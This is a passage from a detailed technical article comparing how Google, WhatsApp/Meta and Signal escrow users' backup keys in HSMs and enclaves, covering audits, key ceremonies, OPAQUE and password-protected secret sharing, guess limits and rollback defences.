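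On 1 August, the auditors visited one data centre and picked two cards from different groups of machines. One ran the second-newest firmware and was draining users who had tested Android 9 before its release. The other ran the newest firmware and had no users yet. The auditors copied the firmware from both chips and compared it with programs they had built from the source code they had reviewed. This was possible because Google uses reproducible builds, meaning the same source code always produces an identical program. The auditors thus established both which code those two chips were running and what it did.

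Hemmel and colleagues could not say the same for a whole cluster, because the firmware of the time required them to inspect every card in it and the five chips were in different data centres. They had no reason to suspect that the others were different, and noted that newer firmware let an inspector confirm the setup of an entire cluster from one chip, if the inspector trusted each chip's attestation key.

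The audit also left out several ways of attacking the system:

- **The supply chain.** A chip that arrived with malicious software could undermine the first firmware load. Hemmel and colleagues call this a known and accepted weakness of the first version.
- **Physical attacks on the chip.** Google's design assumed that someone might steal a chip and take it apart, but NCC Group didn't test whether the chip's defences would hold.
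- **Malicious Android updates.** Google controls Android's signing keys and could send a phone software that copies its data before the vault is involved.
- **Deletion.** Google stores the backups and can destroy them or close the service.

The auditors assumed that Google's staff were not trying to mislead them, including during the visit to the data centre.

A broken chip needs careful disposal because it may still contain the key to every vault in its cluster. Google planned to lock the chip's card in a cabinet until a trained technician could crush the chip in a grommet press, a tool normally used to fix metal eyelets into fabric. The rest of the card would then go through an ordinary shredder, which cuts pieces too large to guarantee that a tiny chip is destroyed. NCC Group confirmed that the facilities existed, but Google had not yet written down the procedure.

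### Who decides which clusters are genuine

Google could also attack future vaults by adding a cluster with different firmware to the list that phones use, much as Apple could by introducing a new fleet. Phones would accept the cluster because they receive no attestation from the chips. Vaults already sealed to the older clusters would remain safe.

The requirement for several employees makes this harder, but Walfish describes it only for the root key. Code in Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, shows that a lower-ranking certificate can sign the list if the root key is at the top of its chain. Neither the white paper nor the audit describes how Google guards the lower-ranking keys, or any check that all phones receive the same list. Such a check would make it harder to give one targeted user a special version.

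Auditors also found that Google could force apps to restore from arbitrary backup data, although the design was supposed to detect any alteration. This was one of the low-risk findings still open after the audit.

### From phone backups to passkeys

Android backups were the vault's first use. According to Google's *Back up or restore data on your Android device*, a backup can include app data, call history, contacts, settings and text messages. Google says the screen lock encrypts "some" of the backed-up data. The screen lock does not protect pictures and videos in Google Photos, or media received in MMS messages from a mobile operator.

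Google extended the same kind of protection to passkeys in 2022. SecurityWeek reports that Google later let people save passkeys from Windows, Mac and Linux computers and introduced a Google Password Manager PIN. On a new device, users now need either that PIN or the screen lock of their Android device.

Chrome's code connects passkeys to Cloud Key Vault, which Google's announcement about passkeys doesn't name. Chromium (2024) encrypts a hash of the PIN directly to dedicated hardware that limits guesses. The browser checks the hardware's keys against a root certificate named "Google Cloud Key Vault Service Root CA", valid from May 2018 to May 2038. It also downloads the list of clusters from the web address that Mayrhofer gave in 2019.

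Other services may depend on the vault. Google's *Get started with on-device encryption* describes the screen lock as a way to recover saved passwords. Google's *How Find Hub protects your data* says that Find Hub, which locates lost devices, encrypts their locations with the technology behind Google Password Manager. Intrusion Logging stores an encrypted record of a phone's activity so that experts can look for signs of hacking (The Hacker News, 2026). Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* describes the screen lock as a recovery factor for these logs. This resembles the vault's design, but Google doesn't say that the vault holds the keys.

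For passkeys on computers, Google uses a separate enclave-based authenticator alongside the vault. According to *Google Cloud Authenticator*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, this service creates passkeys, signs in with them, and handles PIN data and the master key that decrypts all of a user's passkeys. Every 30 days, Chrome renews the user's vault entry against the current list of clusters, and Chrome's code includes a request for the authenticator to do the re-encryption. Users can therefore move to a new cluster without retyping their PIN, but their secrets also depend on the authenticator. The authenticator sends Chrome an attestation of its code, but Unit 42 didn't observe Chrome checking the attestation.

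Unit 42's *Pass the Passkey* found a weakness on the user's computer. When a computer joins an account, Chrome receives the master key from the vault in readable form, and malware already there can steal it. The key also appeared in Chrome's diagnostic log. Google removed it from the log after Unit 42 reported the problem, but the key still passes through the browser's memory. The malware waits for the user to enter the correct PIN, so the vault's limit on PIN guesses doesn't stop it.

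NCC Group's 2018 audit appears to be the only public audit of Cloud Key Vault. Google's 2022 post on passkeys and its current help pages don't cite a newer one, although the vault now protects far more than it did then. Any firmware change would require new clusters, which outsiders can see on the published list. But Google also adds clusters for capacity, and outsiders can't tell from the listed keys which firmware the chips are running.

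## WhatsApp's Backup Key Vault and its outside witnesses

WhatsApp has encrypted messages end to end since 2016, but its backups lacked that protection for five years. Phones uploaded message histories to iCloud or Google Drive, where the cloud company could read or share them, as Doussot, Lacharité and Schorn noted in *End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment* (2021). WhatsApp also knew the key to the backups, according to Julia Hesse, an IBM cryptographer quoted in the Swiss National Science Foundation article *Are your backup data secure?*

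In late 2021, Meta's WhatsApp introduced optional backups that neither WhatsApp nor the cloud company is supposed to be able to open. The phone encrypts the message history with a random 256-bit key before uploading it. Users can keep this key themselves as 64 digits, in which case WhatsApp holds no copy. If they choose a password instead, the phone escrows the key in the Backup Key Vault, a fleet of HSMs running code that WhatsApp wrote. According to Meta's announcement, *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups*, WhatsApp knows only that a key exists in the HSM.

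WhatsApp's *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), the first edition of the system's white paper, recommends that these users also exclude WhatsApp from their phone's general backup. Otherwise that backup could contain a second copy of their messages with weaker protection.

### A password the vault never sees

A phone recovering a Google backup sends the chip a hash of the PIN, encrypted so that only the chip can read it. In a 2023 conference talk, *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups*, Lewi compared this approach with OPAQUE, the protocol WhatsApp uses, which Jarecki, Krawczyk and Xu published in 2018. Anyone who decrypts the hash can guess the PIN offline. With OPAQUE, the HSM contributes a secret to a calculation on the password but never obtains the password or its hash.

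Registration works as follows, with p for the password and H for a function that turns it into an element of a mathematical group:

1. The phone picks a random number r and sends α = H(p)ʳ. Because r is random, α reveals nothing about the password.
2. The HSM picks a secret number k for this user and returns β = αᵏ.
3. The phone cancels out r by computing β^(1/r), which leaves H(p)ᵏ. This value depends on both the password and the HSM's secret, although neither side has shown the other its part.
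4. The phone runs the password and this value through a deliberately slow calculation, which produces an "export key" and a private key for logging in. It encrypts the backup key with the export key.
5. The phone sends the HSM the encrypted backup key and the public half of the login key, both sealed with the HSM's own public key. The HSM stores them with k.

In the version audited in 2021, the HSM derived every user's k from a single secret seed, but Lewi's slides show the HSM choosing a new random k each time.

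To recover the backup key, a new phone sends a freshly disguised α and a temporary public key. The HSM deducts one attempt before it replies, so an attacker who disconnects partway still uses up an attempt. The correct password produces the same login key as before, and the phone uses it to agree on a session key with the HSM. The HSM then resets the count, encrypts the already encrypted backup key again with the session key, and sends it. The phone removes both layers of encryption to get the backup key.

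After ten wrong passwords, the HSM's code locks the record permanently. The phone keeps its own copy of the backup key and doesn't need the vault for routine backups. An attacker who makes nine guesses and then waits for the real user to log in could therefore wait years.

The password is much less secure if somebody breaks into an HSM. An attacker who has k and the stored record can do the phone's part of the calculation for every likely password and see which one matches. The slow step is 100,000 rounds of the standard function PBKDF2, so testing all million six-digit PINs takes 100 billion rounds. A graphics card that computes two billion rounds a second would finish in 50 seconds.

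Doussot and colleagues listed this as a low-risk weakness. WhatsApp replied that many of its users' phones have too little memory to run a stronger function, which makes guessing harder by using a lot of memory. WhatsApp tightened its rules on weak passwords after the auditors raised the issue.

### A reply from the wrong machine

OPAQUE's designers wanted people to be able to log in from a new device with only a password, so the protocol in its general form doesn't check who is answering a login request. Doussot and colleagues worked out how a dishonest server could use this to guess WhatsApp passwords without involving an HSM.

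The attacker picks a common password and prepares a false record for it, using k = 1. When a phone begins a recovery, the attacker intercepts the request, returns α unchanged and attaches the false record. If the user typed the common password, the phone finds the record valid and continues. Otherwise, it stops or starts again. The attacker can therefore tell whether the guess was right by watching what the phone does next.

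The attacker can test only one guess each time a user starts a recovery. But the HSM never receives the request, so it can't count the guess. The attacker also does the slow calculation only once per password and can reuse the result against every user.

WhatsApp solved this by having the HSM sign β. The phone checks the signature before continuing, so it needs the right public key. In the original design, a phone largely trusted whichever vault it connected to at registration. During the audit, WhatsApp decided to build the fleet's public keys into the app instead, so phones receive them when installing or updating it.

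### How many guesses a hostile server gets

Davies, Hesse and their co-authors published the first formal analysis of the protocol at the CRYPTO conference in 2023. They assumed that the HSMs could not be corrupted but that WhatsApp's servers might be hostile. They proved that the protocol strongly protects passwords and message histories, but also that, under certain conditions, a corrupted server can make more password guesses than earlier analyses had suggested. SNSF advises users to choose a strong password, which resolves the weakness.

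The audit report's list of assumptions suggests one way a server could gain extra guesses. The HSM relies on ChatD, WhatsApp's main server, to attach the right user ID to each request. If someone turns encrypted backups off and on again with the same password, a malicious ChatD could withhold the request to delete the old record and present the new registration as a different user's. The HSM would then hold two records, each with its own limit of ten guesses, and a correct guess at either would reveal the password to both. Every further registration with that password would add another ten guesses.

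The extra attempts still fall far short of unlimited guessing. They matter mainly for users whose passwords are among the first few hundred an attacker would try, such as 123456 with a letter added.

### Five HSMs in five data centres

Each cluster, which WhatsApp calls an island, holds part of the fleet's records and has five HSMs that share the same keys. According to the white paper, WhatsApp spreads the vault over five sites so that it can survive two failures at once, such as a broken machine in one data centre and a disaster that disconnects another. The HSMs agree on each change through Raft, a widely used published algorithm for keeping copies of data consistent, whereas Apple described its own voting procedure.

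The encrypted records are on ordinary storage outside the HSMs. As in Google's system, a Merkle tree protects them from tampering and rollback, and the HSM keeps the tree's top hash.

Nobody can add an HSM to a cluster that is already in service. This prevents an operator from adding a malicious one, but presumably also prevents WhatsApp from replacing HSMs as they wear out. A cluster that has permanently lost three of its five HSMs can no longer serve its users, who would have to register again elsewhere.

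WhatsApp also retains the ability to delete accounts. Doussot and colleagues found that someone who compromised ChatD or the servers around the HSMs could lock or delete large numbers of accounts, but not read them. WhatsApp replied that only a very small group of system administrators had the necessary access.

### The key ceremony on paper

The auditors worked remotely. They reviewed setup scripts and an internal wiki page for the key ceremony and advised on the procedure. Their report describes WhatsApp's plans for the ceremony rather than the ceremony itself. WhatsApp later told them that it had followed their guidance "as appropriate".

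The plans begin with a script that creates a "Security World", the HSM manufacturer's name for an environment that several HSMs share. A single master key encrypts all the keys that these HSMs store on their host computers. The script also creates the administrator cards, which are needed to add another HSM, and a set of operator cards. The operator cards authorise the use of two code-signing keys, one for WhatsApp's program and one for its configuration file.

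Another program creates the cluster's own keys, which the HSMs make available only to software with the right signature. The rules also allowed two of these keys to be exported in plain text. Doussot and colleagues thought this permission was needed to store the keys on the host computers, where only signed software can unseal them. But someone who got a different program signed could presumably use the same permission to extract the keys.

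Staff then copy the key files to the other four host computers and use the administrator cards to admit each HSM. The auditors wanted the written procedure to specify exactly how staff would transfer the files.

Next, five participants each build WhatsApp's program from source on their own computers and calculate a SHA-256 hash of the result. Someone builds it again on one of the HSM hosts, and the operator cards authorise its signature. If the hashes match, the host's copy is the program the participants meant to approve.

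The wiki page put this comparison after the signing. Doussot and colleagues recommended doing it first, because if a mismatch were found only afterwards, a signed rogue program would already exist.

Finally, staff remove the keys from both sets of cards. After that, nobody should be able to sign a new program or admit another HSM.

### Wiped or destroyed, one card or three

For this last step, Doussot and colleagues write in their account of the design that WhatsApp destroys the cards, but in their account of the scripts that it wipes them with the manufacturer's formatting tool.

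If the formatting tool leaves some key material on a wiped card's chip, somebody who keeps the card may be able to recover it later. Everyone in the room can see when a card is in pieces, but if it is wiped instead, they have to trust the software. The auditors couldn't examine that software because the manufacturer's product was outside the scope of their review. They advised WhatsApp to destroy the chips with a hammer, scissors or a shredder if it had any doubt about the tool. Their report doesn't record which method WhatsApp used.

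They found a second mismatch in the number of cards needed. The wiki page required three of five card holders to act together, but nobody had updated the script, which created and required only one card. If WhatsApp had run it unchanged, one person alone with the card for a few minutes could have signed another program or admitted a rogue HSM, and wiping the card an hour later would not have undone either.

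Even a threshold of three out of five may be too low. According to the wiki page, the process should withstand dishonesty by a minority of the five, which fits a threshold of three, but all five should sign the code. Doussot and colleagues suggested raising the threshold if WhatsApp wanted to enforce signing by all five. A threshold of five would let one honest participant block a conspiracy that would otherwise need three people.

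Organisations usually avoid requiring every card because losing one would lock them out of their own HSMs. That risk matters little for WhatsApp, which needs the cards only until the ceremony ends and can start again with new ones if one fails. The auditors pointed to a ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash, in which five main participants in different places created secret values and destroyed them. Its design remained secure as long as at least one of the five was not compromised.

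Doussot and colleagues also recommended:

- inviting outside participants, and not relying only on engineers who had built the system
- unpacking the HSMs during the ceremony, with a record of who had held them since they left the factory
- filming from several angles, possibly as a live stream
- publishing the script, logs and recordings so that the public could review them

They also warned that it may be possible to read a smartcard through the plastic of a tamper-evident bag, like those Apple used for its cards.

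### What 35 days of auditing found

Three consultants spent 35 working days on the audit over five weeks in the summer of 2021, mostly reading code. They reported 23 findings and rated one as high risk.

The high-risk finding was that WhatsApp used a signing key of only 512 bits to certify its HSMs, so that phones could tell a real one from an impostor. It was an RSA key, which is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into its primes, and researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. An attacker who broke WhatsApp's key could have impersonated the vault and decrypted backups. The cluster's own RSA keys had 3,072 bits.

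The auditors also found that a key-signing file was accessible in an environment less protected than the HSMs. They thought this could let an attacker bypass the HSMs completely, and rated it medium risk. Both problems concerned how phones recognise the hardware, and attackers could have exploited either without breaking into an HSM.

WhatsApp replaced these signing keys with keys that the HSMs create themselves and built the public halves into its app. The auditors tested the repairs at the end of August. They confirmed that WhatsApp had fully fixed fifteen findings before launch, including all those rated medium or high.

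Eight lesser findings remained. One is that a thief who copies the backup key from a phone once can keep decrypting later backups, because the key doesn't normally change. WhatsApp replied that users can replace the key by turning encryption off and on again. It didn't want to make this easier because a new key means uploading the entire backup again, which costs money for people who pay for data.

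Another of the eight, which the auditors recorded as informational, is that nobody can update the HSMs' firmware, code or configuration once they are in service. The auditors added that this was "as Designed and Intended". In most audits, a system that its owner can't patch would be a serious problem. WhatsApp answered that it was deliberately limiting its own access to uphold its encryption guarantees.

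This makes the audit before launch much more important than for ordinary software. WhatsApp wrote the HSM program in a language that prevents common memory errors, which lowers the risk of a flaw like the one in Google's firmware that could leak the chip's memory. But WhatsApp, like Apple, can fix any remaining error only by moving its users to a new fleet.

The auditors also compared the white paper's technical claims with the components they had reviewed and found no discrepancies. They did not examine the HSM manufacturer's hardware and software, the encryption of the backups or the OPAQUE protocol, although they reviewed WhatsApp's open-source OPAQUE library in a separate project. Their report does not describe a visit to a data centre or a comparison with code from a working HSM, both of which were part of the audit of Google's vault.

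### A second signature for Messenger

The WhatsApp app still has the fleet's public keys built in. Introducing a new fleet therefore requires an app update, which reaches many people and can be reverse-engineered by researchers. To trick a single user into trusting a false fleet, Meta would have to install a special version of the app on that person's phone.

Messenger also uses the vault, and Meta wanted to deploy HSM fleets for it without updating the app. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* described the solution in May 2026. Messenger now receives the fleet's public keys over the air, as part of the HSM's response. Without another safeguard, Meta's servers could easily send one targeted phone a key that no other phone receives.

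Meta therefore brought in Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure for other businesses. Cloudflare signs and logs each set of fleet keys, and Meta adds its own signature. As long as the app requires both signatures, Meta can't introduce a fleet in secret, because Cloudflare would have signed and logged it. An intruder who stole only Meta's signing key couldn't introduce one either.

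How much this protects users depends on what Cloudflare checks before signing, which Meta doesn't explain in its announcement. The signature would be evidence about the HSMs if Cloudflare's staff watched the key ceremony or examined a full record of it. If Cloudflare only confirms which keys Meta submitted, the signature would make a secret fleet harder to hide but wouldn't show what happened to the administrator cards. Both companies are American, so a US court could give orders to both, and Meta also writes the app that checks the signatures.

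Cloudflare already provides a related service for WhatsApp, which protects conversations rather than the escrow. According to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, the service helps secure the distribution of the public keys that encrypt messages between users.

### The evidence Meta has promised

In the same announcement, Meta committed to publishing evidence that each new fleet was deployed securely. It said any user could verify a deployment by following the steps in the audit section of its current white paper. The first edition, from September 2021, had no such section.

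On 25 May 2026, the page where Meta had promised to post the evidence didn't yet contain any. That doesn't mean Meta had broken its promise, because the promise covers only new fleets and Meta says it typically deploys one no more than every few years. People whose keys are in fleets already in service still depend on the 2021 audit and on Meta's word about the ceremony.

Useful evidence is technically possible. The audited scripts use tools for nShield, a line of HSMs now made by Entrust. Entrust offers an attestation tool that can prove to a third party that a key was created in one of its HSMs and can't leave it in readable form. Anyone can check the proof without owning an HSM. Entrust's *Verifying an attestation bundle* explains that the results include the HSM's serial number, the key's permitted uses, and whether key recovery is enabled.

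If Meta published such proofs for the keys in its fleets, outsiders could check some of the settings that concerned the auditors in 2021, including the recovery option. They still couldn't tell whether someone had signed a second program before the ceremony ended, or whether a card had survived it. To find out, they would need the ceremony's recordings and logs, and preferably a witness from outside Meta. Meta hasn't said it will publish the proofs or the recordings.

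### When WhatsApp also stores the backup

Under the arrangement WhatsApp introduced in 2021, Apple or Google stores the encrypted backup, so a WhatsApp employee who obtained a user's backup key would still need the backup file.

WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp introduces cloud backup storage on Android and iOS* (2026) reports that WhatsApp began offering its own backup storage in November, with two gigabytes free. For people who choose it, WhatsApp also holds the encrypted file. These backups are end-to-end encrypted by default, using a passkey or the 64-digit key.

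WhatsApp doesn't keep a copy of the 64-digit key, and WABetaInfo doesn't list a vault password among the default choices. Many people keep their passkeys in iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager. If they lose all their devices, they may have to recover the passkey through Apple's or Google's escrow before they can open their WhatsApp backup.

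## Signal's Secure Value Recovery and its use of attested enclaves

Signal's staff can put new code on their escrow servers at any time. Apple and WhatsApp destroyed their own ability to do this, and Google can do it only by erasing its users' keys. Signal instead relies on the user's phone to check the server's code before sending a secret.

Signal has built three versions of Secure Value Recovery since 2019. It withdrew the third and now runs the second. The service protects account settings, contact lists and group memberships. Message backups came later and depend on a much longer key, which Signal doesn't hold.

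### The 2019 preview

Signal finds a user's contacts through the phone's address book. In the 2019 preview, jlund explained that this would no longer be enough if people could use Signal without revealing their phone numbers. Phones don't save usernames in the address book, so a user who lost the phone would lose those contacts. Other messaging apps keep a readable copy of the address book on their servers, which Signal wanted to avoid.

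In jlund's design, the phone runs the PIN through Argon2, a deliberately slow function, and derives two values from the result. It combines one with 32 random bytes to make a master key. The phone sends the enclave the random bytes, along with the other value as proof of the PIN. A new phone can recalculate both values from the PIN, but it must get the random bytes from the enclave, which returns them if the proof matches and counts a failed attempt if it doesn't.

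The enclave never receives the master key, but the proof it checks depends only on the PIN, so anyone who could read the enclave's memory could test PINs offline. jlund already hoped to split the secret among several kinds of hardware, and eventually among several organisations.

The enclaves used SGX, a feature of Intel processors. According to jlund, SGX was originally meant for copy protection, so that a film service could check that a customer's computer was running the authentic player. In Signal's system, the customer checks the company's computer instead.

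Many attacks on these processors exploit speculative execution, in which a chip starts work on instructions before it knows whether it needs them. Signal's build tools therefore insert a barrier before every conditional branch. The barriers make the program much slower, but people seldom need to recover an account. Phones also reject any server that lacks Intel's latest security updates.

### Green's and Palant's objections

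When Signal introduced the service to its users in 2020, the app repeatedly prompted them to create a PIN, then blocked the screen until they did. Matthew Green, who had analysed Apple's vault four years earlier, chose 9512 to make the message go away. He thought many people would do something similar or reuse their phone's passcode. Signal soon added a way to turn the PIN off.

Green's technical objection was that SGX had a poor security record. Researchers had twice extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with just one such key and control of Signal's servers could write an ordinary program that imitated an enclave, sign a false attestation for it, and ask the real enclaves to copy their entire database to it, as they would for any new machine. Green also expected Signal to eventually use the same system for message backups.

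The security researcher Wladimir Palant calculated that an attacker who got past the guess limit could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in under 14 hours, even at five seconds per guess. He suspected that the US government could order Intel to sign keys for a malicious enclave, though he said he was new to SGX and might be wrong. He also doubted that outsiders would keep checking the enclave's code, because he expected experts to review it once or twice but nobody to keep up with its frequent changes. He recommended dropping the enclaves and requiring strong passwords.

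Signal was preparing a second version by May 2023, when Khadiwala (2023), in *attest*, updated that version's settings in the code library that Signal's apps share. The new version still ran only on Intel hardware, so it didn't address either critic's main point. Signal gives more practical reasons for the change: a newer form of attestation, automatic replacement of failed machines, and Intel processors whose enclaves can hold hundreds of gigabytes. With that much memory, one group of machines can serve all users, whereas the 2019 design spread them over many groups. NCC Group, which had audited Google's vault, also audited this version.

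### Three kinds of chip in three clouds

Signal designed the third version, SVR3, to address its dependence on Intel. Connell and colleagues published the design in 2024. SVR3 splits each secret among Intel SGX enclaves in Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves in Google's and Nitro enclaves in Amazon's. Each combination of hardware and cloud is a trust domain, a unit that an attacker may compromise as a whole. Chip makers usually fix known flaws quickly, so Connell and colleagues considered it unlikely that an attacker would have working attacks on all three before users renewed their keys.

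Signal also considered giving the shares to separate organisations, but reliable and trustworthy partners were hard to find and expensive, so it rents and administers all three sets of servers. The split protects users against a dishonest cloud company or a flaw in one make of chip. Users still depend on the enclaves and on the phone's checks for protection against Signal's own staff, who have access to all three clouds.

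The three kinds of hardware also differ in how much code an outsider must check. Intel's attestation covers a single program, but AMD's covers an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Amazon's covers a packaged program and its supporting files.

SVR3 uses a method called password-protected secret sharing, which dates from 2011, in a version that Jarecki and others published in 2016. It allows several servers to guard a secret with a PIN that none of them ever sees:

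1. Each trust domain creates a random key for the user.
2. The phone disguises the PIN, much as in WhatsApp's protocol, and sends it to all three. Each combines the disguised PIN with its own key and returns the result.
3. The phone removes the disguise and has three random-looking numbers, one from each trust domain. The same PIN always produces the same three numbers.
4. The phone splits the secret into three shares, any two of which reveal nothing about it, and uses each number to mask one share.

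To recover the secret, a new phone repeats the second and third steps with the PIN the user types, then unmasks the shares and combines them. If the PIN is wrong, the unmasked shares are wrong and the phone can't rebuild the secret. The exchange takes one round of messages, and the three trust domains never communicate with one another.

Because the servers can't distinguish a correct PIN from a wrong one, they count every use of a key. The phone sets the maximum number of uses, u, when it stores the secret. After u uses, each trust domain deletes its key for that user, even if every PIN was correct. A phone that has recovered the secret can store it again under new keys, which restarts the count. This deletion is more final than in Apple's vault, where the HSMs can only mark a record as closed.

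An attacker who broke into all three trust domains would obtain the keys but would still have to guess each user's PIN to recover the secrets. They could do this offline, which doesn't take long if the PIN has only four or six digits.

### How many guesses an attacker gets

Suppose there are n trust domains, and the designers want the secret to survive the compromise of any t of them. They therefore split it so that rebuilding it takes t + 1 shares, and testing one PIN takes answers from t + 1 domains. Each domain gives u answers before it deletes its key, so the attacker can collect at most nu answers in total. If G is the number of PINs tested, then G(t + 1) can't exceed nu, which gives

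G ≤ ⌊nu / (t + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. After that many guesses, the attacker has fewer than t + 1 answers left, too few to test another PIN.

Signal chose n = 3 and t = 2. If u is 10, each of the three domains answers at most 10 times. Each guess uses an answer from all three, so an attacker gets 10 guesses. With t = 1, each guess would use only two of the 30 available answers, so the attacker would get 15 guesses: five using Intel and AMD, five using AMD and Amazon, and five using Intel and Amazon.

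The calculation assumes that every domain enforces its limit, but a compromised domain can give unlimited answers. Connell and colleagues state the bound for attackers who have compromised up to t domains, although their proof counts only u answers from each. This makes no difference when t = 2, because every guess needs all three domains and the uncompromised one stops after ten answers. But when t = 1, an attacker who has compromised one domain needs only one more answer per guess, and the other two can supply 20 between them. The bound of 15 would therefore hold only while all three domains were intact.

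Signal's choice to require all three clouds makes the service less reliable, since nobody can recover a secret if one is down. With t = 1, the service would survive the loss of one cloud, but an attacker would need to break into only two. Connell and colleagues accepted the risk of outages because phones keep their own copy of the secret and can store it again elsewhere. If a cloud permanently lost its keys, only users who had lost their phones around the same time would be affected.

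### Why the data never touches a disk

Signal keeps the whole database in the enclaves' memory to rule out the disk rollback that jlund described. For 100 million users, the database takes up 18.5 gigabytes on each machine.

A machine that crashes or restarts loses everything it held. Signal planned to run seven machines in each trust domain, spread over different regions, so that the others still have the data. Signal can't restart them all to install a security update from Intel or AMD. Instead, it starts an updated machine, lets it copy the database from one running identical code, and then switches off an old machine. It repeats this until it has replaced the whole cluster.

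The machines agree on each count through a modified version of Raft, an algorithm which WhatsApp also uses. In ordinary Raft, one machine acts as leader and sends each new entry in a shared log to the others. The entry becomes final once a majority of machines have it.

This doesn't protect against someone in the data centre who puts a device between the processor and its memory. The device can't read the encrypted memory, but it can restore older contents. If an attacker did this to the leader after a guess, the leader would lose its record of the guess and send out a new entry in its place. The other machines would overwrite the original entry with the new one, and the attacker could repeat this indefinitely.

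Connell and colleagues made three changes:

- **Linked entries.** Each log entry includes a hash that depends on all the entries before it. A machine rejects a new entry if the leader's history differs from its own.
- **Larger majorities.** Five of the seven machines must agree, not four. Any two groups of five have at least three members in common, so even if an attacker rolls back two machines, at least one in both groups still remembers the guess. Two groups of four might share only one machine, and the attacker could roll that one back.
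- **A second round.** Once five machines have an entry, the leader tells them to promise never to delete it. The entry becomes final only when five have promised, and no machine answers the user before then.

Connell and colleagues proved that an attacker who rolls back at most two machines can't undo a final entry. But the seven-machine cluster can now survive only two crashes, whereas ordinary Raft would survive three. A cluster's attestation includes the number of rolled-back machines it can tolerate, so a phone can reject a cluster with a weaker setting.

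An attacker might also try to restore only the part of memory that holds one user's count. A Merkle tree exposes the mismatch, as in Google's and WhatsApp's systems. The 2024 software assumed that an attacker could replace memory only in whole pages, but some newer chips encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes. Connell and colleagues had designed but not yet built a defence for Intel and AMD chips, and had none for Amazon's.

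The hardware for a test system serving 10 million users cost $2,110 a month, or $0.0025 per user per year. Connell and colleagues estimated $0.0009 per user for a full-size system serving 500 million. Storing a secret took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took almost as long. Checking the attestations accounted for about 30% of that time.

### New code reaches the data through the phone

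An attestation contains a measurement, a hash that identifies the program in the enclave. Each release of the Signal app includes the measurements it will accept. Signal publishes the enclave's source code, and anyone who compiles it in the prescribed way should get the same measurement. An outsider can therefore check a live server's code remotely, whereas NCC Group had to visit a data centre to check two of Google's chips. The outsider still has to trust Intel's signature and the processor that made it.

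The old enclaves don't pass their data to a new version, so Signal has to release an updated app that accepts the new version's measurement. The phone then takes its own copy of the secret, or recovers one from the old enclaves, and stores it in the new ones. Connell and colleagues say a new release takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal runs both the old and new enclaves in the meantime. Someone who loses their phone before it has stored the secret in the new enclaves must recover it before Signal switches off the old ones.

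Signal could use the same process to attack its users. It could write an enclave with no guess limit and release an app that accepts it, and phones would move their secrets there without prompting the user. Apple could do much the same with a new fleet. But Signal would have to put the new measurement in an app that anyone can inspect. Researchers could then find the missing limit in the published source code or, if Signal withheld the code, notice that they couldn't reproduce the measurement.

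As Palant pointed out, this protection works only if somebody checks. openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), a Linux distributor's copy of the release notes for Signal's code library, lists new enclaves for the second version in May 2025, July 2025 and February 2026. WhatsApp typically introduces a new fleet no more than once every few years. Signal can repair mistakes much faster, but reviewers have to repeat their work several times a year. NCC Group's audit covered the code as it was at the time, and each new measurement means the enclave has changed since.

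### Signal withdrew the three-cloud version

In 2024, Connell and colleagues wrote that part of SVR3 had reached millions of users and that Signal was deploying the rest. Signal's *Releases* show that the code library began supporting SVR3's production enclaves in version 0.49.0, around June 2024.

In January 2025, Signal removed SVR3 from the part of the library that its apps use, and on January 31 it deleted a "deprecated" SVR3 field from its server code. By early April, the release notes that openSUSE copied included the line "Completely remove SVR3 support", with no reason given.

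The second version is still in use, and Signal updated its production enclaves in February 2026. It has the modified consensus protocol, so an attacker would still have to roll back more machines than the cluster tolerates. But it runs only on Intel hardware, and its enclaves store the secrets directly and control access with a value derived from the PIN. Anyone who could read their memory could start guessing PINs offline. The main weakness Green described in 2020 remains, and the three-cloud bound on guesses does not currently protect any users.

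### Why Signal's message backups don't use the PIN

Until 2025, Signal offered no cloud backup of messages, and many people who lost their phones lost their message history. That September, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* (jimio, 2025) announced an optional backup service, starting with a test version for Android. The service backs up a user's text messages and the last 45 days of photos and other media for free. For $1.99 a month, users can also keep older media.

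Signal protects message backups with a recovery key of 64 random letters and digits, although Green had expected it to use the PIN. The phone generates the key and never sends it to Signal, so the user has to write it down or save it in a password manager. If they lose both the key and the phone, nobody can open the backup.

A key that long has about 330 bits of randomness, so guessing it is infeasible even for someone with a copy of the backup and no limit on attempts. The messages remain secret even if every enclave fails. jimio attributes the choice to Signal's aim of holding as little data as possible, and says that Signal put security first wherever it conflicted with another goal. This approach is close to what Palant recommended, except that the phone chooses the password. However, users must now look after a long secret, which escrow was supposed to make unnecessary.

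Signal does use the enclaves in a smaller role, to protect old backups if the recovery key is stolen. The recovery key normally stays the same, so someone who had collected old backups and later stole the key could otherwise open them all, including messages the user had since deleted. *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* (Connell, 2026) describes how Signal prevents this. Each backup's encryption also depends on a second secret, called a forward secrecy token, which the phone stores in a new deployment of Secure Value Recovery. When the phone makes a new backup, it overwrites the old token, and without that token the recovery key no longer opens the old backup.

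This deployment is called SVR-B. Signal's *Releases* show that its functions reached the apps' code library in July 2025, about six weeks before jimio's announcement. A flaw in SVR-B would do far less damage than one in the PIN service. An attacker who read the tokens would still need the recovery key. If the enclaves lost the tokens, the latest backup would be useless, but jimio expects the phone to make a new one within a day. Someone who no longer had the phone could not replace the backup.

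### People who gave their keys away

Attackers soon began asking users for the key. On 26 June 2026, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications*, a warning about Russian intelligence officers who pose as messaging apps' support accounts. It lists the targets as current and former officials, military personnel, political figures, journalists and key officials in Ukraine. The attackers had taken over individual accounts without breaking the apps or their encryption.

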